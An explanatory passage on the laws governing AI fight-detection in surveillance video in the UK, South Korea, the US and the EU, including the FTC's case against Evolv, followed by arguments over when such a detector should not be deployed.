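The UK has no general equivalent of the AI Act. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires police forces and local authorities to take account of a code of practice on surveillance cameras. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, including large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

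Public bodies in Great Britain also have a duty to consider equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same duty applies to a police force that buys a fight detector, so relying on the supplier's assurances would be risky.

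South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires risk management, human oversight and record-keeping for "high-impact" AI. Its list of high-impact areas includes the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigations and the operation of transport facilities, but doesn't explicitly include fight detection. Whether the law covers a detector in a station may depend on how the authorities interpret those categories. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also bars fixed cameras in public places from recording sound, so a station couldn't simply switch on a camera's microphone as a second way to detect fights.

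The United States has no federal law that sets accuracy standards for software that detects crimes in surveillance video. Some cities require their council to approve surveillance technology before the police use it. The main national constraint is the law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforced against the scanner company Evolv in November 2024.

Evolv's walk-through scanners were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone took into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later introduced a more sensitive setting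 but said it would still miss some knives and might require more staff.

The company agreed to a settlement, so no court tested these allegations. The proposed order banned misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It didn't require the company to reach any particular detection rate.

The case matters to sellers of camera software because the FTC objected to a lack of evidence as well as to false statements. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count as being about "false and unsubstantiated claims". Suppose a company advertises that its software detects 99% of fights, and its only evidence is a test in which the software detected 50 out of 50. That result supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 6%, so the 99% claim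 would be unsubstantiated even if it were true.

A law against deception gives companies a reason to promise less, but it doesn't make detectors better. A supplier that openly states a recall of 40% hasn't deceived anyone. The buyer has to decide whether 40% is enough, and could share the blame if it relied on that figure to remove guards.

### When a detector should not go ahead

An assurance case can show that a detector works as claimed, but some people would object even to one that worked perfectly. They argue that software that judges everyone's movements in a public place makes people behave as if they were under suspicion, and that better accuracy would only make it more intrusive. The same cameras could also be used later for other purposes, such as monitoring a protest or identifying people.

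EU law already reflects part of this argument by banning some uses regardless of accuracy. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including predicting that an individual will commit a crime, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the ban on emotion recognition has an exception for safety. A detector that recognises a punch does none of these things, so opponents of fight detection are asking for a wider ban than the EU has adopted.

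Supporters can reply that the cameras are already there, that a detector needn't identify anyone, and that a victim on an empty platform has a strong interest in someone noticing. This is a good argument for a narrow detector in a place with real violence. It is weaker in a quiet place, where nearly every alert will be false and nearly everyone the police stop will be innocent, like the student at Kenwood High School.

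An assurance case must define the event clearly enough for testers to count the misses, and some proposals fail this requirement regardless of the argument about privacy. People can usually agree on whether someone was punched, but not as readily on who is "walking around for no reason", one of the behaviours in the Berlin tender. Two reviewers could watch the same clip and disagree without either being wrong. Without a right answer, testers can't calculate a miss rate, so they can't show that the detector works. The Commission's draft describes a related problem with emotion recognition, citing serious concerns about its scientific basis because people express emotions so differently.

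A station should also reject a detector if paying for it would mean cutting staff who now catch more incidents than the software would. It should do the same if nobody is available to answer the alerts, or if armed police would arrive before a trained person had checked the picture. In these cases the detector could leave people less safe even if it met its recall target.

The money might also do more good if spent on brighter lights, a help button or another member of staff on the platform, which could reduce violence without recording how passengers move. The station should compare these options before it buys the detector and runs a trial, because contracts, trained staff and concern for its reputation will make it harder to cancel afterwards. It can keep refusal a real possibility by publishing which results would lead it to cancel the purchase, and by giving the final decision to someone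 who didn't propose the system.
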